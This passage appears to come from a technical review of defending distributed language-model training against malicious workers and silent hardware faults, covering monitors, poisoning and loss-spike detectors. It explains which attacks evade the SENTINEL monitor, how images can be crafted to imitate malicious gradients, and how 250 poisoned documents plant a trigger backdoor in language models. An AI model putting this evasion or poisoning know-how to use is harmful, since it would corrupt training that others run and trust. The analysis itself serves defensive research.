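| Gradients: random | 9.60 | 3.82 | 100% | 1 |
| Gradients: 100 steps old | 10.16 | 3.83 | 100% | 7 |
| Gradients: noise in the normal range | 4.18 | 3.94 | 79% | 211 |
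| Gradients: all signs flipped | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0% | – |
| Gradients: random 1% of signs flipped | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0% | – |

The monitor prevented nearly all the harm from attacks that would otherwise have ruined the run. Most bans took six or seven steps because the monitor normally bans a worker only after five violations. It banned workers that sent random gradients after just one step, because real activation gradients are tiny by comparison.

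The monitor missed every attacker that flipped the signs of activation gradients, whether it flipped 1%, 10%, 30% or all of them. Dolatabadi and colleagues don't say why, but a likely reason is that activation gradients vary around zero from batch to batch, so their running average is close to zero. If the average for one entry is 0.01 and the honest gradient is 1, they are 0.99 apart, and flipping the gradient's sign only increases that to 1.01. Honest gradients would also differ in sign from such an average about half the time, so the sign test wouldn't help. Activations have a more stable average, which fits the monitor's success in detecting flipped activations.

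The researchers also tested attackers that knew how the monitor worked. These attackers kept their own running average and sent messages that drifted away from it towards a chosen target. The monitor detected all of them, but an attacker with that knowledge would do better to flip gradient signs.

Flipping every sign may do little harm because most replicas still send correct gradients. When two of eight replicas reverse their gradients, the average for the stage just before them still points the right way. It is half its normal length, but AdamW largely cancels that change. Farther back, reversals from several stages combine, so some of the earliest layers may have received wrong gradients.

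Backdoors are even harder to notice. Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle* reports that an attacker planted one from a single middle stage without visibly harming the model's performance on its training task.

### Does the threshold limit the damage?

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that undetected attacks can do only limited harm, and they support this with a theorem. It says that, with momentum SGD and a fixed detection threshold $\tau$, the average squared length of the gradient eventually falls to at most

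$$\frac{C_2\zeta^2+D\sigma^2}{\alpha},\qquad \zeta=\frac{\gamma\,G\,\tau}{L_\Omega(1+\gamma)}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the ordinary gradient noise, and $\alpha$, $C_2$ and $D$ depend on the optimiser's settings and the loss's curvature. The attackers contribute $\zeta$, which grows in proportion to the threshold. It also depends on the malicious share $\gamma$ of a stage's replicas, on how strongly a change in activations can affect the parameter gradients ($G$), and on the distance measure's maximum sensitivity to changes in a message ($L_\Omega$).

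However, the proof has a gap. It requires every undetected change to be small, but the supporting lemma shows only that small changes go undetected. A large change can also go undetected if the distance measure doesn't respond to it. For example, flipping every sign in a message changes it by twice its length, and the monitor didn't detect this. The experiments also used AdamW and a moving threshold, which the theorem doesn't cover.

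The missed sign flips raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.17 nats. An increase of 0.17 nats means 18% higher perplexity, although Dolatabadi and colleagues call the effect of undetected attacks negligible. Random variation probably doesn't explain the increase, because the loss varied by less than 0.01 when they repeated two other attacks with five random seeds each. The loss was about the same with and without the monitor, so the weakness of these attacks, not the threshold, kept the damage small.

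### The conditions it needs

The verifiers must be honest and see every message. Honest workers must also run the first layer and the last two, because these handle the text and compute the loss. The monitor learns what is normal from the clean warm-up, and it wrongly flagged many honest workers when the researchers switched it on much earlier than step 1,000. It stayed reliable with up to 60% of the attackers active at the same time, but false positives rose sharply beyond that.

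It also needs an honest majority at every stage, which is hard to guarantee with only eight replicas. The main experiment placed exactly two attackers at each affected stage. If each worker instead had an independent one-in-four chance of being malicious, a given stage would have four or more attackers, and so no honest majority, 11% of the time. Across the 13 stages open to outsiders, the chance of this happening at least once is about 79%.

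Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a formula for how many attackers random assignment can tolerate. For this grid at 95% confidence, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. With 100 replicas per stage, it would allow about a third of all workers to be malicious.

### Larger and longer runs

Detection was less consistent in larger runs, where three in eight workers at each affected stage were malicious. With 256 workers training the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the monitor caught only 26% of attackers that added noise to their activations. The loss was 3.98, compared with about 3.90 under the types of attack where it caught every attacker. With a 1.2-billion-parameter model and 64 workers, it caught none of the attackers that added noise to activations or gradients, though the loss rose by less than 0.1. When attackers of the same model sent old activations, it banned five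 honest workers for every three attackers. Dolatabadi and colleagues say they did little tuning for these runs.

Another test ran SENTINEL in SWARM on 128 separate cloud machines. Over 2,500 steps, it caught 67% to 75% of attackers without banning any honest workers, and training continued without diverging. In a simulated run of 30,000 steps with the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the final loss was within 0.01 of that from clean training on all three text collections. In that simulation, half the workers at each affected stage were malicious, but only one began attacking at a time.

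The largest run trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 176 workers. The monitor caught 69% of the attackers, and the loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 for clean training. The run processed only about 490 million tokens, or one for every eight parameters, so it covers just the beginning of the training a model of that size would normally need.

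## Can corrupted data alone make training diverge?

A worker that computes honestly on corrupted data has less power than one that makes up its messages. It can't send any vector it likes, because its gradient has to come from some example at the model's current parameters. Corrupted data has still made a small image classifier diverge under plain SGD, but the attacker saw the parameters at every step, and the same attack only slowed training under Adam. In language models, unusual text sometimes triggers a loss spike, apparently in combination with the state of the model and the optimiser.

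### What one example can do

Logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer, shows the limit clearly. For an input $x$ (a list of numbers), a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and parameters $w$, the loss and its gradient are

$$\ell=\ln\!\big(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x}\big),\qquad \nabla\ell=-\frac{1}{1+e^{\,y\,w\cdot x}}\;y\,x.$$

The fraction is always between 0 and 1, so the gradient is never longer than the input. If the training software rejects inputs longer than 10, no example can contribute a gradient longer than 10, whatever its label or the model's parameters. Ten poisoned examples in a batch of 1,000 then contribute at most 0.1 to the average gradient.

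Within that limit, a poisoned example can produce a much larger gradient than a clean one. Suppose $w\cdot x=5$ for some input whose correct label is +1. With the correct label, the fraction is 0.0067, because the model already fits the example. With the wrong label, it is 0.993, about 150 times larger. If 1% of the copies of this input have the wrong label, their combined gradient is therefore larger than that of the other 99%. Training then lowers $w\cdot x$, but only to $\ln 99\approx4.6$, where the two gradients cancel and the model still gives the correct label a probability of 99%.

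Bounded inputs also limit the curvature, to at most $R^2/4$ if no input is longer than $R$. Gradient descent on the whole dataset with a learning rate below $8/R^2$ therefore never raises the loss on the combined data, however many of the examples are poisoned, though enough poison can still make the final model useless.

A deep network has no fixed cap of this kind. The gradient for an early layer includes the weights of the later layers as factors, so the largest gradient an example can produce depends on the current parameters. Poisoned data that first enlarge those weights can produce larger gradients later.

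### When data can replace messages

For some models, an attacker can achieve the same result with data as with messages. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved this for personalised federated learning, in which each participant $n$ has its own model $\theta_n$ and a shared model $\rho$ ties them together. Training minimises

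$$\sum_n L_n(\theta_n)+\lambda\sum_n\lVert\rho-\theta_n\rVert^2,$$

where $L_n$ is the loss on participant $n$'s data and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the tie. The best shared model is then the average of the participants' models.

Suppose each model is a single number, and ten honest participants have so much data that their models stay at 0. An attacker who wants the shared model to be 1 needs its own model to be 11, since the average of ten 0s and one 11 is 1. It could send messages as if its model were 11, or it could make up examples, label them as a model with the value 11 would, and train honestly on them. With enough examples, its model ends up close to 11.

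Under the theorem, a converging gradient attack can bring the shared model to a given target if and only if some dataset can bring it arbitrarily close to that target. The theorem assumes convex losses, a constant learning rate and a suitable tie between the models. It also assumes that any participant with enough honest data recovers its preferred model, whatever the others contribute. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that linear and logistic regression meet this last condition.

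This doesn't contradict the cap on each example, because the theorem sets no limit on the number of examples. The method also sums the losses on a participant's examples instead of averaging them, so a participant with more data has more influence. For linear regression, a single example is enough, but its input has to grow in proportion to the number of participants and its label with the square of that number, so a basic outlier check could catch it.

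On MNIST, an attacker with 2,000 crafted images made a linear classifier label every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on, even though ten honest participants held 60,000 images between them. Some of the crafted images had pixel values outside the valid range, and an attack using only valid images needed far more of them. Farhadkhani and colleagues' gradient attack failed when they replaced the squared distance in the term tying each participant's model to the shared one with the plain distance, which limits each participant's influence on the shared model.

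The theorem's conditions exclude divergence, because they cover only attacks that converge and lead to a finite target. They also exclude most deep networks, whose losses aren't convex and in which many different parameter settings compute the same function. The theorem still applies to a network's last layer if the other layers stay frozen and the attacker can find inputs that produce the internal values it needs.

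Data poisoning is also harder to expose than a false message, because the attacker can hand over its whole dataset and prove that it did the computation correctly. Recomputing a worker's output, as Lu and colleagues proposed for pipelines, would reveal no error.

Robust aggregation removes much of the advantage of sending made-up messages. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, consider $n$ workers, of which $f$ are corrupted. Even if the corrupted workers can only change their data, no training method based on gradients can guarantee an excess loss below the order of

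$$\frac fn\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu},$$

where $\zeta$ measures how much the honest workers' gradients differ and $\mu$ how quickly the gradient grows as the loss rises above its minimum. A trimmed mean with worker momentum achieves the same order against workers that send anything at all. The proof requires losses on which every point with zero gradient is a global minimum, so it doesn't cover a network that can get stuck in a worse basin.

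### Images that imitate a malicious gradient

In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) tested how far this applies to neural networks. They used gradient inversion, a technique from privacy research that reconstructs a person's training data from the gradient those data produced. They started instead with a gradient the attacker would like to send, and searched for images that produce a gradient close to it.

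At every training step, the attacker

1. computes gradients at the current parameters on its own clean images
2. uses them to work out a malicious gradient
3. adjusts the pixels of some poisoned images, step by step, until their average gradient is as close as possible to the malicious one
4. adds the poisoned images to the batch.

An exact match may not exist, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 pixel values, while the gradient has one entry for every parameter of the network. Geiping had already used gradient matching for poisoning in *Witches' Brew* (2020), but the goal was to make a network misclassify one chosen image rather than to ruin the network.

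Bouaziz and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, with four runs for each setting. Using poisoned images, they tried to reverse the average gradient, turn it at right angles, or shift it as in the Baruch attack. With plain SGD and averaging, the shift did the most harm. It made three of the four runs diverge when 1% of each batch was poisoned, although every poisoned image had valid pixel values. The other two attacks at most slowed training slightly. One likely reason is that the attackers chose the shift that would move the combined gradient farthest, and under plain averaging a larger shift always moves it farther.

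Under Adam, the images only slowed training. The table gives the best validation accuracy with the shift attack and the epoch in which the network reached it.

| Share of poisoned images | Best accuracy | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.1% | 4 |
| 1% | 66.3% | 6 |
| 5% | 66.3% | 7 |
| 10% | 65.7% | 10 |
| 20% | 62.1% | 22 |

Bouaziz and colleagues explain that Adam normalises the combined gradient, so training can't diverge as abruptly. That can't be the whole reason, because when the attackers sent the malicious gradients directly, accuracy under Adam was about 10%, the level of random guessing, even at 1%. The images must have reproduced those gradients too poorly to have the same effect.

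Multi-Krum, a robust rule that averages several of the gradients closest to the others instead of picking one, helped against some attacks but not all. It was set to tolerate 10% poison. With 5% of each batch poisoned, it accepted 91% of the images that imitated the shift, and accuracy dropped sharply. It accepted almost none of the images that imitated a reversal.

The attacker must know the current parameters, the optimiser and the aggregation rule, have clean data similar to the training data, and insert new images at every step, but doesn't need to see the other images in the batch. A participant in an open training run might have much of this access, but someone who plants text on the web and waits for a company to collect it has almost none. Bouaziz and colleagues call the threat model impractical for now. They also found that the attack weakened when the poisoned images had to resemble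 real ones.

One smaller test is relevant to short poisoned intervals. The researchers trained a simple network on 1,000 points in a square, each labelled by whether exactly one of its two coordinates was above 0.5. They then took a single training step on data in which copies of one mislabelled point made up 10%. For the worst choice of point, accuracy fell close to random guessing. With 0.5% poison, the same drop took several steps.

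### Spikes in language models

The best-known spikes involved no attacker. PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model from 2022, had roughly 20 during training, according to *COPUS* (2026). The team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped a few hundred batches, and the spike didn't return. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023) reports that the team later fed the skipped data to the model and saw no spike, so the data alone weren't enough to cause one.

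A model with two parameters shows how data and parameters can cause a spike together. It computes $w_1w_2x$, and the correct output is $x$, so any pair with $w_1w_2=1$ is perfect. The loss is $x^2(w_1w_2-1)^2/2$, and its curvature at a perfect pair is $x^2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the case $x=1$ as the smallest model with a loss spike. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies a small error in $w_1w_2$ by roughly these factors:

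| Parameters | Ordinary batch ($x=1$) | Unusual batch ($x=3$) |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1=1,\ w_2=1$ | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| $w_1=2,\ w_2=0.5$ | 0.58 | −2.8 |

Both pairs give the same outputs, so they have the same loss. Training on the unusual batch makes the error spike for the second pair but not the first, and skipping that batch prevents the spike.

In language models, one kind of unusual batch contains repeated text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, reports that batches at which spikes occurred often contained long runs of the same few tokens. But a sequence that caused a spike in a larger model might not cause one in a smaller model, or after the data was reshuffled. These sequences also appeared in batches without spikes.

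They removed every document in which a sequence of 1 to 13 tokens repeated 32 times or more, and made the training software ignore the loss on any such text that remained. In a comparison of two runs, ignoring these sequences eliminated many, but not all, of the spikes in the gradient norm. It did not affect the norm's slow growth over the run, which tended to coincide with more frequent spikes.

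Repetition may be harmful because it stops gradients from cancelling. If 4,096 tokens each contribute a gradient of length 1 in an unrelated direction, their average has length about 1/64, compared with 1 if all the gradients are the same. Once a model has learned to predict repetition, its loss and gradients on such text would be small, so repetition would do the most harm early in training. Consistent with this, *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two spikes at the very start of training to text with very little variety, such as one token filling the entire context.

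Duplicated documents in the same run instead caused brief dips in the loss, presumably because the model had just seen the same text. The developers found no measurable effect on training.

### Skipping the data doesn't always help

Recent attempts to prevent spikes by removing data have had mixed results. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Ling language models, attributes spikes to interactions between the data and the optimiser's state. When the training system detected a spike, it skipped the update and randomly mixed the same data into later batches. The developers say this reduced the harm from spikes, so most of the skipped data were presumably harmless when used later in training.

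By contrast, *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) found that skipping batches only delayed the sudden spikes in its small models. The researchers skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from its recent level and restored the optimiser's earlier state, but the instability returned with other batches. They concluded that the problem lay in the parameters and the optimiser, and that filtering the data did not address the cause.

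*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a 375-billion-parameter run in which the monitoring system restarted training from the step 200,500 checkpoint more than forty times, because a spike kept recurring about 20 steps later. Training got past the spike only after the run went back to step 200,000. If the final attempt used the same batches, the model must already have been in a vulnerable state at step 200,500.

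Loss spikes can also occur without unusual data. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that they occurred with several random orderings of the dataset during training of MIST, a model for chemistry. The loss didn't recover by itself, so these runs failed to converge. The developers fixed the problem by moving the normalisation layers and lowering $\beta_2$ in the optimiser. *COPUS* describes spikes that followed planned increases in batch size. The learning rate rose at once, but Adam's second moment still reflected the old gradients, so the steps were briefly too large.

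The timing of spikes also suggests that the model's state contributes to them. In the 70-billion-parameter run described in *K2-V2*, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training. If bad batches spread evenly through the data were the only cause, the spikes would be spread evenly too.

Even when data do set off a spike, the damage may not last. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes a model trained on text, molecules and proteins, suggests that occasional batches with large gradients probably caused the model's spikes. Checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike had essentially the same loss on held-out data. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* describes the mechanism behind spikes in large runs as an open question. None of these cases shows what an attacker could do by choosing text to suit the model's current state, as Bouaziz and colleagues did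 with images.

### Why 250 documents are enough for a backdoor

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a language model produce gibberish, but only after a particular trigger phrase. The model still wrote coherent text without the phrase, so this result isn't evidence that poisoned text made training diverge.

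The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. They tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the data, and trained three models for each setting. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 200 at every model size, and a rise of 50 already indicated noticeably degraded text.

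For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Even if each of those tokens had a loss of 12 nats, about the loss from guessing uniformly among 200,000 tokens, they would add only 0.00002 nats to the average loss over the run, which is too little to see on a loss curve. Similarly, in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a one-billion-parameter model trained with data for various experiments mixed in had no significant spikes and closely followed the original model's loss and gradient norm.

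Such a small number of poisoned documents can work because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so its gradients do little to undo what the model learns about the trigger. An attacker who wants to ruin the model's ordinary predictions, however, has to overcome the gradients from all the clean text at every step. This explanation goes beyond what Souly and colleagues tested, but they did find that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the data.

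Concentrating poisoned data in a short interval also seems to be a poor way to plant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues resumed training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they put more poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the switch. They suspect that the model has to train on poisoned data for a certain number of steps, however many poisoned examples each step contains. When they continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, the backdoor slowly weakened.

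## Which signals reveal a poisoned step, and what can be done then?

Engineers can catch a poisoned update before the workers average their gradients, after averaging but before the parameters change, or after the whole model has changed. The later they catch it, the more steps they may have to repeat, from a single step to thousands, because the checkpoints saved in the meantime may also be damaged.

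### What each signal shows

Each worker can check its own gradient for NaN and infinity and share the gradient's norm with the others. This adds only one number per worker, so it works even in an all-reduce. A worker with a failing chip will normally report an abnormal norm truthfully, but a malicious worker can report a false one.

Averaging makes a single bad gradient much harder to see. Suppose 999 of 1,000 workers send the same gradient with norm 1, and the last sends one with norm 100 at right angles to it. Before averaging, the bad gradient's norm is 100 times that of the others. After averaging, the combined gradient has a norm of 1.004, which looks normal.

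The norm does not measure a gradient's direction, but a monitor can compare directions using the cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two gradients divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for gradients at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Honest gradients often have low similarity. If each consists of the true gradient plus independent noise ten times as long, the similarity between two of them is only about 0.01. Comparing one worker with the average of 99 others raises this to about 0.07, while a reversed gradient would score about −0.07. A monitor can detect that difference if the noise is spread over millions of directions, but honest workers with unusual data may also score low.

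After averaging the gradients, the software can check the global gradient norm before clipping, the optimiser's moments and the size of the update it is about to apply. Later signals appear only after the update has changed the model. The loss shows the effect of a poisoned update at least one step late, because the software measures it in the forward pass, before that step's update.

The loss can also fail to reveal the fault at all. On the 15 faulty machines that Ma and colleagues studied, the error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's norm, and the pretraining loss looked the same as on healthy hardware while the parameters drifted. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a defective GPU's intermediate results with correct ones and found wrong values well before the loss changed.

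A fault that hardly changes the loss at first can do more harm than one that makes it jump. Xia and colleagues injected faults into different parts of a language model. Faults in the queries and keys, from which the model computes attention scores, barely moved the loss at first but left the largest differences at the end of training. Faults in several other parts caused large jumps in the loss that mostly faded.

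| Signal | What it catches | What it misses | What else sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before averaging** | | | |
| NaN or infinity in a worker's gradient | Overflow, severe bit flips | Every finite error | Code bugs, low-precision arithmetic |
| A worker's gradient norm | Oversized gradients | Reversed gradients of normal length | Unusual batches |
| Agreement in direction | Reversed gradients | Small, steady shifts | Honest workers with different data |
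| **After averaging** | | | |
| Global norm before clipping | Very large contributions | Wrong directions, diluted errors | Ordinary gradient spikes |
| Update size | Widespread corruption that gets past clipping | Wrong updates of normal size | Sudden changes in learning rate or batch size |
| Optimiser's moments | Infinite or inflated second moments | A first moment that points the wrong way | Ordinary gradient spikes |
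| **After the update** | | | |
| Training loss | Damage to current predictions | Slow drift, backdoors | Hard batches, ordinary instability |
| Largest attention scores | Faulty score computation, enlarged query or key weights | Faults elsewhere in the model | Gradual growth in attention scores |
| Parameter norm | Runaway or frozen parameters | Movement in a wrong direction at constant length | Weight decay, learning-rate changes |
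| Held-out evaluation | Lasting loss of ability | Damage outside the tests, backdoors | Changes in the data mix |

A sudden jump in the largest attention scores is unusually strong evidence of corruption. Altenbernd and colleagues note that these scores normally change smoothly between steps, and that even an unusually large parameter update wouldn't multiply them by many powers of ten.

Hardware sensors may add little to detection. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest combining their detector with readings such as temperature and power consumption. But Zheng and colleagues compared defective GPUs with healthy ones and found no difference in temperature limits, clock frequency or the GPUs' own error counts. In their experience, only checking the computed results reveals the fault.

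### Why matching checksums don't prove the model is clean

A checksum is a short number computed from a long list so that almost any change to the list changes the checksum. Workers in data-parallel training can compare checksums of their parameters without sending the parameters.

Suppose eight workers each hold a copy of a parameter at 0.500, and the correct average gradient is 2. With a learning rate of 0.01, plain SGD should move every copy to 0.480. If worker 3 averages correctly but makes an error in the subtraction, its copy might end up at 0.470. Its checksum then differs from the other seven, and it can copy the correct parameters from one of them.

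If worker 3 instead sends a slope of 802, the average is (7 × 2 + 802)/8 = 102, and every worker moves its parameter to −0.520. All eight checksums match because all eight copies hold the same wrong value.

To detect an error that is already in the average, two machines have to do the same computation on the same data. Ma and colleagues propose adding a "shadow" worker that repeats a different worker's computation at each step and compares the gradients. With 1,000 workers, one shadow would reach every worker within 1,000 steps, which is quick enough for a fault that occurs at every step. If a worker is faulty in only 1% of its steps, the shadow would need about 100,000 steps on average to catch it.

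Checking the arithmetic directly takes less computation but is less reliable. In a matrix product, for example, the sum of each output column must match a value that software can compute from the inputs. Ma and colleagues found that such checks didn't reliably detect errors on their faulty machines, possibly because many faults occur outside matrix multiplication. Of the 23 defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, only about 17% first showed an error in standard matrix multiplication.

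Zheng and colleagues also measured how much computing checksums of intermediate results slows training. Checking only where machines exchange data slowed it by 4.3% but covered less than 6% of the computation by their measure. Computing checksums after every GPU routine covered 74% but made training almost eight times slower. On two GPUs, these more frequent checksums also made errors less frequent, probably because they changed the timing of the computation.

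### A score for loss spikes

The report on *K2-V2* defines a loss spike by comparing the loss with its recent history. If $y_t$ is the loss at step $t$ and $m_t$ is the median loss over a trailing window, the score is

$$z_t=\frac{y_t-m_t}{1.4826\;\mathrm{MAD}_t},\qquad \mathrm{MAD}_t=\operatorname{median}_{s\in W(t)}\,|y_s-m_s|.$$

MAD stands for median absolute deviation, the typical distance between the loss and its running median. The factor 1.4826 converts it into a standard deviation if the noise is bell-shaped. The window $W(t)$ covers about 1% of the run, or 12,500 steps. Any step with a score above 5 counts as a spike.

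With a median of 2.00 and a MAD of 0.01, the limit is a loss of 2.074. A loss of 2.05 scores 3.4 and passes, while a loss of 2.10 scores 6.7 and is flagged. Using medians keeps a few extreme losses from inflating the baseline and hiding the next spike. If the noise were normally distributed, the rule would flag about one clean step in 3.5 million.

The K2 team applied the score to the finished run and to the branches they had abandoned after restarts. Spikes were especially frequent in the first 20% of training. Spikes in the gradient norm followed a similar pattern, but the norm's ordinary level rose until about halfway through the run and then fell. A fixed limit on the gradient norm would therefore have been stricter in the middle than at either end.

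The score is a poor detector of lasting damage because its baseline adapts. If a collapse raises the loss from 2 to 10 and the loss stays there, the collapsed steps make up half the window after about 6,250 steps. The median then moves to 10, and the score returns to normal.

For live monitoring, the team used fixed limits. An alarm went off only when every loss in a recent window exceeded a lower limit and at least one exceeded a higher limit. With limits of 2.2 and 3, for example, a window of losses ranging from 2.4 to 3.5 would trigger it, but a single loss of 9 followed by normal values would not. A permanent plateau at 2.5 would not trigger it either, so this alarm can miss a run that fails to converge. An alarm with a narrow window and low limits warned the team, while one with a wider window and stricter limits automatically restarted the run from a checkpoint.

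### A test for jumps in update size

Altenbernd and colleagues designed a detector that can react before the loss does. For each group of parameters $P$, it computes the root mean square of the AdamW updates $U_{t,p}$ without weight decay, and keeps the largest result:

$$R_t=\max_P\sqrt{\frac1{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}U_{t,p}^2}.$$

It then measures how far this value and the gradient norm before clipping, $\lVert G_t\rVert$, have jumped since the previous step:

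$$\Delta R_t=|R_t-R_{t-1}|,\qquad \Delta G_t=\max\big(0,\;\lVert G_t\rVert-\lVert G_{t-1}\rVert\big).$$

The detector flags a step if

$$\Delta R_t>\frac{\mu}{\alpha\sqrt{\Delta G_t}}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of $\Delta R_t$ during warm-up, and $\alpha$ sets the sensitivity. The detector also flags any step with an infinite or NaN gradient norm.

A jump in the gradient norm lowers the bar for the jump in update size. With $\alpha=0.05$, the setting in the main experiments, the limits are:

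| Rise in gradient norm | Jump in update size needed for an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | No finite jump is enough |
| 0.01 | 200 times the average |
| 1 | 20 times the average |
| 100 | 2 times the average |
| 10,000 | 0.2 times the average |

After a very large rise, almost any change in update size sets off the alarm. Altenbernd and colleagues justify the square root by saying that $R_t$ grows with the square root of the update's magnitude. This seems wrong, because doubling every update doubles $R_t$. The formula is better understood as a rule that worked in their tests. It also depends on the usual size of the gradient norm, so another model may need a different $\alpha$.

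The test is poor at detecting corruption confined to a few parameters. If 100 parameters in a group of a million take a step 3.2 times the normal size, the group's root mean square rises by only 0.05%. The test may also become less sensitive late in a run, because $\mu$ stays fixed after warm-up while the learning rate falls. At a tenth of the peak learning rate, the same fault causes a jump a tenth as large.

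When the detector flags a step, the software recomputes it from the same data and model state. Altenbernd and colleagues stress-tested this over 10,000 steps with repeated faults in the backward pass.

| Model | Runs per condition | Clean loss | Loss with faults | Loss with faults and recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60M | 12 | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350M | 6 | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3B | 3 | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

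The detector slowed training by 1% or less. Each fault set training back about 30 to 40 steps without the detector, while each alarm required repeating only one step. The researchers switched the faults off during recomputation, so every repeated step was clean, but real hardware could fail again. They also didn't test the detector against an attacker.

Xia and colleagues later retested it on two models with about a billion parameters or fewer, using six GPUs. They injected 813 faults over about 800 steps, corrupting either 10 or 100,000 values each time. The table shows how much higher the final loss was than in a clean run.

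| Protection | Llama, 10 values | Llama, 100,000 values | Qwen, 10 values | Qwen, 100,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.017 | Diverged | 0.023 | Diverged |
| Loss-spike alarm | 0.017 | 0.115 | 0.022 | 0.125 |
| Update-size detector | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| TrainSDC | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

The update-size detector prevented divergence but removed only about 40% of the harm from small faults. Large faults caused jumps it could detect, but many small ones probably went unnoticed, which may be why the final loss was higher with 10 corrupted values than with 100,000. TrainSDC did best, but it is Xia and colleagues' own method, and it too repeated flagged steps without faults.

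In this test, the update-size detector slowed training by 11% to 12%, compared with the original 1%. Much of the difference probably comes from the length of a step, because the detector examines every parameter once per update, however many tokens the update covers. Altenbernd and colleagues' largest model took almost 12 seconds per step, while Xia and colleagues used small batches that a similar model would process much faster.

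TrainSDC computes queries and keys twice and compares their checksums, because errors in them barely show up in later signals. It also reduces the harm from undetected bit flips. For a gradient of about one millionth, one of the middle exponent bits is 0, and flipping it multiplies the gradient by 65,536. TrainSDC multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass, which multiplies every gradient by the same factor. That bit is then 1, so flipping it divides the gradient by 65,536 instead. TrainSDC then scales the gradients back down by 2¹⁵ before clipping them. The scaling protects against many random flips, but not against a flip in the highest exponent bit or a malicious worker.

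### Why most alarms are false

Corruption is rare, so even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. If a share $p$ of steps is corrupt, and the detector flags a share $r$ of corrupt steps and a share $f$ of clean ones, the share of alarms that are genuine is

$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r+(1-p)\,f}.$$

In a run of 100,000 steps with 10 corrupted ones, a detector that catches all 10 and falsely flags 0.1% of the clean steps raises about 100 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms are genuine.

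Google's experience was similar. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) says that the training system repeated about 0.25% of steps because of suspected silent data corruption, and that 6% of these repeats revealed a genuine hardware error. That is about 250 repeated steps and 15 genuine errors per 100,000 steps. The report doesn't give the number of errors the system missed.

Fault-injection experiments avoid this problem by making faults common. In the 10,000-step runs by Altenbernd and colleagues, about 3% of steps were faulty. At that rate, a detector that caught every fault and had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have been right in 97% of its alarms. The team saw no false alarms in fault-free training with $\alpha=0.05$. If that covers all 21 fault-free runs, the underlying false-alarm rate was probably below 0.002%, though this estimate applies only to small models early in training.

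Short tests can't establish such low rates. Another TrainSDC check measures how much each layer's output changes the size of the activations passing through the model. It compares each worker with the median of the others, much as SENTINEL does for messages between pipeline stages. Xia and colleagues tried several thresholds, with these results for the Llama model.

| Threshold setting | False alarms in 200 clean steps | Faults caught, 10 values | Faults caught, 100,000 values |
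|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 17 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| 2 | 1 | 17 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 17 of 48 | 41 of 48 |

The threshold of 2.5 was chosen because it gave no false alarms in 200 clean steps. But a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1.5% would have about a 5% chance of achieving the same result, and it would raise about 1,500 false alarms in a run of 100,000 steps. The strictest threshold caught every fault, but it would have caused one clean step in six to be repeated.

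Running a detector separately on each worker makes false alarms more frequent. If 1,000 workers each have an independent false-alarm rate of 0.1%, at least one of them raises a false alarm in 63% of steps. Altenbernd and colleagues note that checking after averaging avoids this, because all workers reach the same decision. However, an alarm raised after averaging doesn't show which worker is faulty.

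Whether a false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on the response to each alarm. Repeating one step for each of the 110 alarms in the example adds 0.11% to the run. If the workers rewound 500 steps each time, they would repeat 55,000 steps, more than half the run. Excluding a worker after each alarm would remove up to 100 healthy ones. Automatic responses therefore need to cause little disruption, and more disruptive responses need stronger evidence.

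A low-compute alarm can trigger a more reliable check. The Gemini system repeats a suspicious step and compares checksums from each device to find the source of the error. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues) describes AEGIS, which also has two stages, a sensor followed by a verifier.

### What a repeated step can prove

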